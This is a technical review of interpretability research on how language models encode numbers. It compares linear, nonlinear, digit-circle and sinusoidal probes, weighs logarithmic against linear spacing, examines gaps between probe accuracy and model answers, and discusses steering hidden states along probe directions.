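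Padding numbers with leading zeros gives them all the same length, so 47 becomes 0047. *Number Cookbook* (2024) found that this improves models' addition, but did not test magnitude probes. In a probing experiment, padding would not fully control for digit count, because the number of leading zeros still reveals how many digits the original had.

A test of spelling needs pairs of numbers whose shared digits are a poor guide to how close their values are. For example, 399 and 400 have the same length and differ by only 1, but share no digit in the same position, while 400 and 499 share their first digit but differ by 99. If a probe fitted without any numbers in the 400s put 400 just above 399 and well below 499, neither length nor a memorised value for the first digit could explain the result.

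## Linear, nonlinear and digit-by-digit probes that fit the same data

Even if a model stored only a number's digits, a linear probe could recover the exact value by taking a weighted sum of them. Probes that look for digits or wave-like patterns can fit the same hidden states just as well. A good fit therefore doesn't show how the hidden states store a number.

### A code with no magnitude in it

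Suppose a model stores the numbers from 0 to 99 in twenty on/off features, ten for the tens digit and ten for the units digit. For 42, "tens digit is 4" and "units digit is 2" are on, and the other eighteen are off. A linear probe can give each tens feature a weight of ten times its digit and each units feature a weight equal to its digit, so that

estimate = 10 × tens + units.

The probe's prediction is right for every number, so R² is 1. But no feature in the model rises with the number's size. The probe, not the model, multiplies by ten and adds, using weights it learned from the researcher's labels.

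The same features also give an R² of about 0.99 for the logarithm of the numbers from 10 to 99, because the logarithm of a two-digit number is very nearly the sum of a term that depends on the tens digit and a term that depends on the units digit.

Leaving the nineties out of training would expose the digit code, but a random split wouldn't, because every digit would almost certainly still turn up in both positions. Without the nineties, the feature for a tens digit of 9 would never be switched on during training, and a lightly penalised ridge probe would estimate 90 to 99 as 40 to 49. Leaving out the forties is a weaker test because 4 is near the middle of the digits, so the estimates would run from about 46 to 55, which is not far off.

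Now suppose the model stores each digit d as a point on a circle,

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)),

so that the digits sit like hours on a clock face, with 9 next to 0. The best linear estimate of the digit is 4.5 − cos(2πd/10) − 3.08 sin(2πd/10). It gives 0 and 4 the same value, 3.5, and 5 and 9 the same value, 5.5. Its R² is 0.63, both for one digit and for a two-digit number with a circle for each digit. Extra circles with shorter periods raise the score.

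| How the model stores each digit | R² of the best linear probe |
|---|---|
| One on/off feature per digit | 1.00 |
| Circle with period 10 | 0.63 |
| Circles with periods 10 and 5 | 0.81 |
| Circles with periods 10 and 5, plus an odd/even feature | 0.84 |
| Circles with periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2, plus an odd/even feature | 1.00 |

A linear R² near 1 on two-digit numbers would rule out the plain circle but would still be consistent with on/off features or a full set of circles.

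### What a nonlinear probe adds

Researchers often check whether a representation is linear by comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one. Gurnee and Tegmark used an MLP probe with 256 hidden units. The table gives the MLP probe's held-out R² minus the linear probe's for three sizes of Llama 2.

| Data set | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
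| US places | +0.020 | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| New York City places | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 |
| Songs, films and books | −0.042 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| News headlines | −0.097 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison on written numbers, using probes that predicted each number's base-2 logarithm, and the MLP again had no clear advantage. They conclude that number values can be represented linearly "or at least near-linearly". Gurnee and Tegmark call their result strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or are at least linearly decodable.

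Only the weaker claim follows. An MLP can improve on a linear probe if the hidden states hold information that the linear probe misses. With the plain circle, an MLP could raise R² from 0.63 to nearly 1, so a negligible gain is evidence against that kind of code. With on/off digit features, the linear probe already scores 1, so an MLP can't improve on it, even though the model could do all its arithmetic with the separate digits and never compute a magnitude.

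The comparison can also miss nonlinear information. The MLP scored lower than the linear probe in 9 of the 18 cases. An MLP of this size can closely imitate a linear probe, so its lower scores suggest overfitting or poor training. For the 7B model, the MLP has about a million weights, compared with 4,096 for each target of the linear probe. For places worldwide, the MLP's gains are small in absolute terms but amount to 13 to 19 percent of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained.

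Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that, instead of combining country labels, a latitude probe might add a direction for the latitudes of cities to a separate one for the latitudes of lakes. They tested this by holding out one type of entity at a time. For Llama 2 70B, the error on places worldwide rose from 0.113 to 0.147, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. It stayed at 0.149 for historical figures and rose from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. The probes for places and people therefore mostly use something that the types share. That could be a set of country labels, because a city and a lake in France would have the same label.

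They guess that the model has reference points at several scales, such as countries and neighbourhoods, and represents a place as a weighted mix of the nearest ones. They also think the model itself can combine these points linearly to get an absolute position, as a probe would. If so, the probe's sum would fairly describe the model's own computation, but the probe's score can't show whether the model does this.

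### A circle for each digit

Zhu and colleagues' linear probes had a very high R² but rarely recovered the exact number, and their MLP probes did no better. The hidden states probably still encoded the exact number. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2,000 and trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the hidden state at the last token linearly to two coordinates, which should match the digit's point on a circle. The angle of the predicted point gives the digit.

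On 200 held-out numbers, the probes got every digit right 91 percent of the time for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onward. When Levy and Geva tried other bases, base 5 reached 67 and 72 percent, and none of the rest exceeded 16 percent. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions almost never gave the exact value. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so its tokenizer doesn't supply the separate digits. Levy and Geva also report evidence that the probes extend to numbers written as words, without training on them.

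These results rule out a model that stores a number only as a position along one axis, because no linear map can turn that position into the units digit, which repeats every ten numbers.

They don't show that the digits lie on circles. If the model had an on/off feature for each digit value, a circular probe could still read every digit correctly by giving the feature for digit k the weights cos(2πk/10) and sin(2πk/10). The model could also have a magnitude direction alongside the digits, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the hidden states may hold several redundant representations. Llama 2 7B seems likely to have more than one, because a single period-10 circle for each digit wouldn't allow linear estimates as close as those Zhu and colleagues got at layer 10.

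### Sine waves across the whole range

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used sine waves over the whole range from 0 to 999 instead of a circle per digit. They probed input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their sinusoidal probe describes each integer by a fixed list of sines and cosines and learns to pick the integer that best matches an embedding. They compared it with a linear probe, a log-linear probe and one that describes integers in binary.

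The sinusoidal probe recovered the exact integer with near-perfect accuracy in nearly every model, including for numbers left out of training, and consistently beat the others. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely have the wave pattern. That model still made errors on only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions, so accurate arithmetic doesn't seem to require the pattern in the input embeddings. (Later layers might still create it.)

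Kadlčík and colleagues say that their result contradicts the finding that models encode numbers linearly. But they scored the linear probe by rounding its estimate to the nearest integer, a very strict standard. Over this range, a linear probe with an R² of 0.9999 and normally distributed errors would typically be off by about 3 and give the exact integer only about 14 percent of the time. The embeddings can therefore contain both a direction that tracks magnitude very closely and finer information that this direction lacks. The comparison with the binary probe is fairer, since it has the same structure and scoring.

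In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended the method to hidden states in ordinary text. Their probe learns the frequency, phase and height of each wave. Across six models, its accuracy on unseen numbers was usually above 90 percent, and most of the weak results were in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts didn't work well on ordinary text.

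Periodic patterns in a model's embeddings are weaker evidence that it has learned digit structure than a successful probe. A Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, and researchers have treated spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 as a sign of digit structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. Both had these spikes, and the LSTM had more power at period 10. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but was at chance on the LSTM's.

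Fu and colleagues also prove that this can happen. Power at period 10 means that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, in 1 and so on differ from one another. If the vectors within each group vary much more than these averages do along the same directions, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at the same periods.

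### Spacing by value or by logarithm

Researchers also disagree about how models space numbers along a magnitude direction, partly because of the word "linear". Zhu and colleagues found that a linear function of the hidden state predicts log₂ of the number, and they used the logarithm as the target in all their probing experiments. Their result is compatible with logarithmic spacing.

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing directly. They took groups of numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, found each group's average position along one component, and fitted

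gap between group i and the next ≈ α·βⁱ.

Spacing by value would give a β of 10, and logarithmic spacing a β of 1. A β below 1 means that large numbers are more compressed than on a logarithmic scale. The analysis used both PCA, which ignores the numbers' values, and PLS, which was fitted to the raw values.

| Model | β from PCA | β from PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
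| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PLS gives a higher β in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that PLS fits a direction to its target, which stretches the spacing towards the raw values. They also chose the layer separately for each method, which may account for some of the gap. The spacing along a fitted direction is therefore poor evidence of the model's own spacing.

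PCA avoids that problem, but its results range from well below 1 to somewhat above it, so they are better evidence of strong compression than of a logarithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the PCA positions barely follow the order of the numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.41, so β means little there. In Pythia, the random letter strings that AlQuabeh and colleagues used as a control had a β of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers, so some of the compression may come from string length.

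Cacioli analysed the distances between 26 numbers and found that logarithmic spacing fit better than linear spacing at all 16 of the middle and late layers analysed, in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli also fitted distances of the form |aᵏ − bᵏ|, where k = 1 is linear spacing and k close to 0 is logarithmic, and the best k was about 0.01.

To reconcile the linear and logarithmic findings, Cacioli proposes that the overall arrangement is logarithmic but compressed so smoothly that it looks linear over short ranges, which would explain why linear probes succeed. AlQuabeh and colleagues make a similar point about studies of narrow ranges. But Cacioli also says Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets fit better than logarithmic ones. Zhu and colleagues in fact used logarithms throughout, so their results never conflicted with Cacioli's on this point.

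The reconciliation also can't fully explain the results of probes fitted to raw values. Suppose a hidden state contained only the logarithm of a number, and the numbers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A linear probe for the raw value would have an R² of 0.92 over one order of magnitude, 0.62 over three and 0.26 over nine. A probe with a high R² for raw values over a wide range would have to use something besides a single logarithmic axis, such as digit features or a curve through several dimensions.

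Unlike a probe's R², distances provide evidence against a code made only of on/off digit features. In such a code, 10 would be exactly as far from 91 as from 21, so distances wouldn't follow size as Cacioli observed. But large distances can hide a smaller digit code, and Cacioli's numbers are a poor test for one because, of those above 10, only 15 doesn't end in zero. Cacioli accepts that any smooth compression would produce similar correlations and claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm.

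### Errors, longer numbers and targeted edits

Which code a model uses should affect the mistakes it makes, how it handles numbers longer than those in training, and how its output changes when a researcher edits the hidden state in a way that makes sense for only one code.

| Code | Typical error | Probe fitted to two-digit numbers, tested on 142 | A targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, spaced by value | Same size for all numbers | Estimate above 99 | The shift that turns 39 into 40 turns 79 into 80 |
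| One axis, spaced by logarithm | Proportional to the number | Estimate above 99 | The shift that turns 20 into 40 turns 40 into 80 |
| On/off features for each digit | One wrong digit | Misses the hundreds digit | Swapping the tens feature turns 39 into 89 |
| A circle for each digit | One wrong digit, often a neighbour, with 9 next to 0 | Misses the hundreds digit | Turning the units circle one step turns 39 into 30 |

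The errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B look like digit errors. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. A person who adds column by column and forgets to carry makes the same kind of mistake, so these errors don't have to come from how the model stores numbers.

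Their comparison task avoids that objection. They asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6 percent of the time when that was the units digit, 3 percent for the tens and 8 percent for the hundreds. If the model used a magnitude axis, the hundreds should have been by far the easiest. However, in Cacioli's comparisons of expressions such as "three dozen", the instruction-tuned version was more accurate when the ratio between the two quantities was larger. The model may use digits when they are available and something closer to a magnitude otherwise.

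If a logarithmic axis had equal noise everywhere, errors would be proportional to the number n. In Cacioli's measurements of the same instruction-tuned model, the spread between five sentences along the main magnitude axis shrank roughly as n^(−0.19). If that spread acted as noise on a logarithmic scale, errors would grow as n^0.81, slightly more slowly than the numbers. But the spread between sentences may not be noise that affects the model's answers.

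The most useful test for longer numbers would be to train a probe on short numbers and apply it to longer ones. Zhu and colleagues trained on all their lengths together, and Levy and Geva split their numbers at random, so neither result shows whether a probe transfers in this way. Štefánik and colleagues looked at numbers up to 10¹⁸, which Llama 3 splits into pieces of up to three digits. Their probe used the hidden state at the last piece to recover the piece before it with 99 percent accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three pieces and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. This result suggests that the model stores the pieces separately, and it is hard to explain with a magnitude axis alone.

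Zhu and colleagues found that, at each digit of an eight-digit number, a linear probe could estimate the value of the digits so far, such as 123 at the "3" of 12345678. The model could be storing a running total, or it could be storing separate digit features that the probe combines in a weighted sum. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at one digit, the model's answer changed only by that digit's contribution, which fits separate digits better than a running total.

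Levy and Geva tested an edit whose success only a digit code would explain. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375+0=" and, at layer 3, reversed the hidden state along the two directions of one digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit without carrying, turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, and in 47 to 50 percent its answer was closer to that number than an error of one in the edited digit would be. A linear edit aimed at a specific number produced that number less than 1 percent of the time.

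The digit directions clearly affect the output, but most edits did not produce the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may already have passed on some of the information before layer 3. The linear edit's failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a magnitude direction, because editing an approximate direction would rarely produce an exact three-digit number even if the model used it.

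Edits based on sine waves also have some effect. In the smallest Llama 3 model, Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that their probe misread (0, 4, 977 and 999) until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. Štefánik and colleagues moved hidden states towards vectors that their probe read as the right answer, which corrected up to 30 percent of a model's multiplication errors and 42 percent of its division errors. Because this second edit supplies the answer, the result shows that later layers can use such a vector, but not that they normally do.

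How much these waves matter also depends on the model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of directions along which swapping two runs' positions also swaps their answers to arithmetic questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions that best matched the wave pattern produced about 84 percent of the full set's effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 best-matching directions produced only 23 percent and the other 11 produced 7 percent, so most of the effect required both groups. When Juan and colleagues edited the waves directly, the intended number became the top prediction 52 percent of the time in Llama and about 5 percent of the time in Gemma, which is close to chance.

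A model can also contain a structure that suits a task but use a different one to do it. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, which could be used to work out which month comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, with no sign of the period of 12 that a circle of months would need. A probe for the circle would succeed but suggest the wrong computation.

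*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes an editing test for a logarithmic code in Qwen3-4B, using comparisons of lengths. The test takes values from other questions and uses them to replace the part of the hidden state that should hold the difference between the two numbers' logarithms, and a separate part that should hold the difference between their units. The model's choice should then follow the new differences. But each part has 512 dimensions, enough to hold digits as well as a logarithm. A stricter test would swap the logarithm part between pairs with the same ratio but different digits, such as (20, 40) and (35, 70). If that part holds only the difference in logarithms, the swap should have no effect.

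## Quantities a model encodes but cannot state

Probes sometimes recover a quantity or comparison that the model gets wrong when asked. The model may encode the answer without being able to state it, but the gap could also arise because the probe had far more training on the task or computed the answer itself.

### Which is larger, 580 or 5.7 × 10²?

Yuchi and colleagues also asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer the 1,600 mixed-notation test questions, giving one worked example with each. They trained a linear classifier on the 8,000 training questions to predict whether the first number was larger from the hidden state at the question's last token. Guessing would score 50 percent.

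The last two columns show the models' answers after fine-tuning, which means further training on the task.

| Model | Answers, one example (%) | Probe (%) | Answers, fine-tuned (%) | Answers, fine-tuned with probe loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
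| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the probes were on average 39 points more accurate than the models' answers. The models were right 100 percent of the time when both numbers used the same notation, so they don't have a general problem with comparing numbers or reporting the result.

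### Could the probe be doing the comparison?

Suppose the last hidden state contains log a along one direction and log b along another. A linear probe can then easily identify the larger number from the sign of log a − log b, even if the model itself never compared them.

The probe may not even need magnitudes. Both numbers in a pair had the same number of digits, so their first digits usually settle the question. If the numbers were drawn evenly from each length, the first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. A probe that compared only first digits, and guessed when they were equal, would score

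8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18, or 94.4 percent.

Subtracting the first two digits of one number from the first two digits of the other would score 99.4 percent. The seven probes scored between 93.5 and 98.9 percent, so this method could account for all of their scores.

Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models do more than this. They also compared the numbers using a magnitude probe's separate estimates of a and b, and using a probe trained to predict log₂(a/b) from the last hidden state. The second method was more accurate for every model at every ratio. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much better still on close pairs, and Yuchi and colleagues infer that these four presumably compare the numbers internally. That is plausible, but the last hidden state might instead hold the leading digits in a form that a classifier can use better than a magnitude probe can.

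One could use probes to find the earliest layer at which both numbers' leading digits are readable from the last token. If the comparison became readable only several layers later, the model would probably have computed part of the comparison in between.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, ran a test like this on addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, 800 sums of three-digit numbers, of which it got about half wrong. From the hidden state at the equals sign, they trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last few layers, three of their four kinds of probe were right more than 90 percent of the time. To score that well, a probe must have been right on roughly 80 percent or more of the sums that the model got wrong. (A plain linear probe, which had to produce the digit by rounding a single estimate,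 did poorly at every layer.)

Probes at layer 5 could decode each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but probes for the sum only succeeded much deeper in the network. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have been able to get the sum from the digits at layer 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum that is already in the hidden state.

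This is good evidence that the later layers contribute something, though 560 training sums may be too few for a probe to learn addition from separate digits. It also doesn't show the same for comparisons, which a linear probe can do with a single subtraction and no carrying.

### One worked example against 8,000

The two columns in the table are hard to compare because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the models saw one example and received no training. The single example also had odd effects.

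Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever the values. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 always gave the first instead. They suggest that the models copied the position of the example's answer, although the example they print has the larger number first. A model that always picks the same position scores 50 percent whatever its hidden states encode, so these scores are poor evidence about what the model could work out.

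More examples helped every model, with little further gain after about five, and removed the position bias in Llama 2 and Mistral. But the small models stayed near chance on pairs within about 7 percent of each other, and their answers got worse as the numbers got longer, while the probes' answers did not. The models also did not struggle in the same way with numbers in the same notation, which suggests that the prompt was not the whole problem. The position bias probably arose because the models copied a position when they had no firm answer.

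Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a bias towards one answer can also hide a correct ranking in the model's own output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time, so the model seemed to encode far more about validity than its answers showed.

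But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 89 percent of the time. The model always favoured "yes", but less strongly when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cutoff by fitting one number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly by centring the scores on the cutoff. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the model's own scores almost disappeared (0.989 against 0.980).

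The same check would be easy to run on numbers. If Llama 2 always gives the second number but assigns it a lower probability when the first is larger, the comparison affects the output and can be detected without a probe.

### How much fine-tuning repaired

Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the probes' 8,000 training questions, training only a small set of weights added to the attention layers. The models' average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, which cut the gap with the probes from 39 points to 5. Llama 3.1's answers became more accurate than its probe had been.

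Most of the original gap therefore disappears once the model gets the same training data as the probe. This is strong evidence that the one-shot scores understate what the models can learn to do. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning connected an existing comparison to the output or taught the models a new one. Fine-tuning on a few dozen questions would help distinguish these two possibilities, because a model that already makes the comparison should need few examples to start reporting the result.

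They also fine-tuned with an extra term that rewards the model for making the comparison easy to probe:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

With the probe attached 90 percent of the way through the layers, average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, to 94.8 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accounted for half of the total gain. Out of 1,600 questions, Llama 2 answered two more correctly, and Llama 3.1 answered ten fewer correctly.

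Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But the probe loss also gives the model the correct comparison a second time, and that extra supervision might help even if the model never uses what the probe reads. A similar loss for the magnitudes themselves brought no improvement, perhaps because they were already accurate. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never changed the hidden states while a model was answering, so the experiment can't show that the models use the comparison.

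### Too late in the layers

The information might also appear too late in the network for the model to use it. The best magnitude probes for scientific notation were near the top of the network, and the comparison became readable in later layers than the magnitudes did. To answer, a model has to identify the larger number and then retrieve its first token. If it completes the comparison only in the last few layers, there may be too few left to retrieve the token.

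In support of this, Yuchi and colleagues found that probe performance in the first three layers correlates strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers. For the probes in the table, the correlation is only 0.45.

Seven models is a small sample for such a claim. A correlation among seven points has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Five of the models answered between 50 and 58 percent of questions correctly, so the pattern depends heavily on the other two, both based on Qwen models. Something else about the Qwen family could explain their higher accuracy.

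The few-shot results also suggest that the comparison doesn't have to become available so late, since more examples improved the answers without adding layers. The extra examples might have made the comparison available in earlier layers. Probing each layer with one example and then with five could test this.

### Durations, distances and mixed units

Cacioli found a similar mismatch for quantities with units. Besides the 26 plain numbers, the study covered 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. As with the plain numbers, the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fitted a logarithmic arrangement better than a linear one. But both models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or distances was larger.

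| Comparison task | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Two quantities mentioned in a short context | 90.6 | 86.3 |
| Durations | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Distances | 49.7 | 50.0 |

The questions mixed units, so a model might have to compare "1 year" with "200 days". Cacioli found that hidden states were less similar for the same quantity in two different units than for different quantities in the same unit. The registered plan for such a result was to repeat the test with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres. Cacioli didn't do this, arguing that the models were at chance regardless of format. But they had only been at chance on the mixed-unit questions, and the repeat was meant to test whether the mixed units were the cause.

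Models might also do poorly on these questions because their hidden states don't distinguish similar durations. The durations span about seven orders of magnitude, so hidden states could follow a logarithmic arrangement overall without separating durations that differ by a factor of two. In Cacioli's number questions, the larger quantity was at most three times the smaller. If the duration questions used similar ratios, the overall arrangement is weak evidence of whether the models had the information they needed.

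When two nearly equal quantities have different units, the one in the larger unit has the smaller number, as with 1.2 m and 110 cm. A model that went only by the unit, or only by the number, would be right about half the time. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found behaviour close to this in several Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, which were accurate when two quantities were far apart and unreliable when they were close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76 percent of the variance in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while the true ratio of the lengths explained 2 percent.

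Mistral scored 50 percent on plain digits for a different reason. It chose the same option every time. Cacioli infers that the model encodes the magnitudes but cannot read them out to compare them. That doesn't fit well with its 75 percent on the harder expressions, which used the same answer labels. Cacioli also reports that both models answered the plain-digit questions almost perfectly (97.6 and 99.4 percent) in a separate intervention experiment. Mistral can evidently compare digits and report the result, so something about the first set of questions probably made it favor one option.

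### Readable before the output changes

Tracking models during training provides some of the clearest evidence that output can lag behind hidden states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether Pythia models match verbs to singular and plural subjects. After 512 training steps, a probe could tell singular from plural in the 6.9-billion-parameter model's hidden states, but the model's own scores did not yet reflect the difference. The same early gap appeared in every agreement test in which the probe had started near chance, so the probe wasn't just reading something obvious from the input.

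In one setup, the study took hidden states from training step 1,000 of a smaller Pythia model and used the fully trained model's output layer to turn them into token scores. Accuracy rose from 80 to 92.5 percent, so the early hidden states held information that the model's own output layer had not yet learned to use.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a longer delay between when probes can separate a model's possible answers and when its output scores rank them correctly. The study tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, on tasks about answer formats, not quantities. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes separated the two possible answers almost perfectly at every model size. The output scores took much longer to become accurate. In the largest model, these scores ranked the answers correctly 52 percent of the time at step 1,000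 and 91 percent at the end of training.

Xun also pushed the hidden states along each probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, this changed the answer no more than pushing in random directions did. In four of the five exceptions, the answer moved the wrong way, and chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

This is evidence that a direction can be easy to read and still be a poor way to change the output. It is weaker evidence of a delay, because no reliable effect appeared at any stage. The probes scored near-perfectly after less than 1 percent of training, which suggests they may have picked up something obvious in the prompts. Running the same probes on untrained models could have revealed this. The push may also have been too small, although Xun found no larger effect at the other strengths tried. Its standard length was 1, while the largest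 model's hidden states typically had a component of 2.16 along the direction by the end of training. The results of a repeat on two OLMo 2 models were consistent with these findings, but they count as weak evidence under the study's own rules.

### Larger and newer models

The large gap between probes and answers in mixed notation appears in small models that have to answer immediately. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which also don't reason before answering, scored 94 and 92 percent on the same questions when given one example. Those scores are no better than comparing first digits would achieve, and with more examples both models still got only 75 to 85 percent of the closest pairs right.

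Later models do very well on ordinary comparisons. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number in a list, sorting a list and choosing the interval that contains a number.

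Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, writes that leading models still routinely fail at simple comparisons. But Ni's overall scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 combine comparison with other tasks, such as rounding and converting between formats. Neither study gives a separate score for comparing numbers in different notations.

Models that reason first can also avoid the problem by converting both quantities to a common form, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often did when comparing quantities with different units. Outside researchers can't fit probes to GPT-4.1's hidden states, so they don't know whether it encodes the correct comparison in the cases it still gets wrong.

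## Changing a quantity by adding along its direction

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answer by pushing the hidden state along it while the model runs. At a chosen layer and token, they replace h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a magnitude direction of length 1 and α sets how far to push and which way. The later layers then work from h′ instead of h. If v is a direction for birth year and α is positive, the model should name a later year.

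For a small push, the output changes by about

α(g · v),

where g lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each number of the hidden state. A response therefore shows that the later layers are sensitive to v. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on v to reach its answer. One can move a car by pushing it, but cars don't normally run that way.

### Reading a quantity and carrying it

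The probe's list of weights, w, describes how to read the quantity off the hidden state. The hidden state may change along a different direction when the quantity changes, so w may be the wrong choice for v, even though it is the obvious one.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers,

h = (y + n, n),

where y is the quantity and n is something unrelated, such as the topic of the text. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers y exactly, because (y + n) − n = y. Yet the second number contains no y at all. The probe gives it a weight only in order to subtract n from the first number. When y rises by 1, the hidden state moves along (1, 0).

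In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example, with a brain signal as y and a heartbeat as n, to warn neuroscientists about trusting the weights. A surgeon who relied on them might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the signal as to the channel with that information.

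They also give a correction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and ŷ is the probe's estimate, the direction that carries the estimate is

a = Σw / Var(ŷ),

which equals the covariance of each number in h with ŷ, divided by the variance of ŷ. In the example, y and n are unrelated, so the first number has a covariance of Var(y) with the estimate and the second has a covariance of 0. The formula gives a = (1, 0), as it should.

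*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that the two directions are guaranteed to agree in language models only if the hidden states vary equally in every direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) warns that classifier weights in neural networks pick up distracting signals in the same way.

The choice of direction affects how we can interpret an intervention. In the example, pushing along (1, −1) raises the first number and lowers the second. If later layers use n for something else, the push disturbs that too. If they respond only to the second number, the output changes even though that number never contained y. Pushing along (1, 0) avoids both problems. But the correction can't remove a confound, so if fame and population rise together, the corrected direction for population will include fame.

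Some probes need less correction than others. If the numbers in h are not rescaled first, the first PLS component weights each one by its covariance with the quantity, so it is already a carrying direction. Ordinary least squares gives a reading direction. Ridge regression falls in between, because a large penalty makes its weights nearly proportional to the covariances. This may partly explain why Emneby and colleagues could change birth-year answers with a ridge direction but hardly at all with an unpenalised one.

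### Later birth years and higher towns

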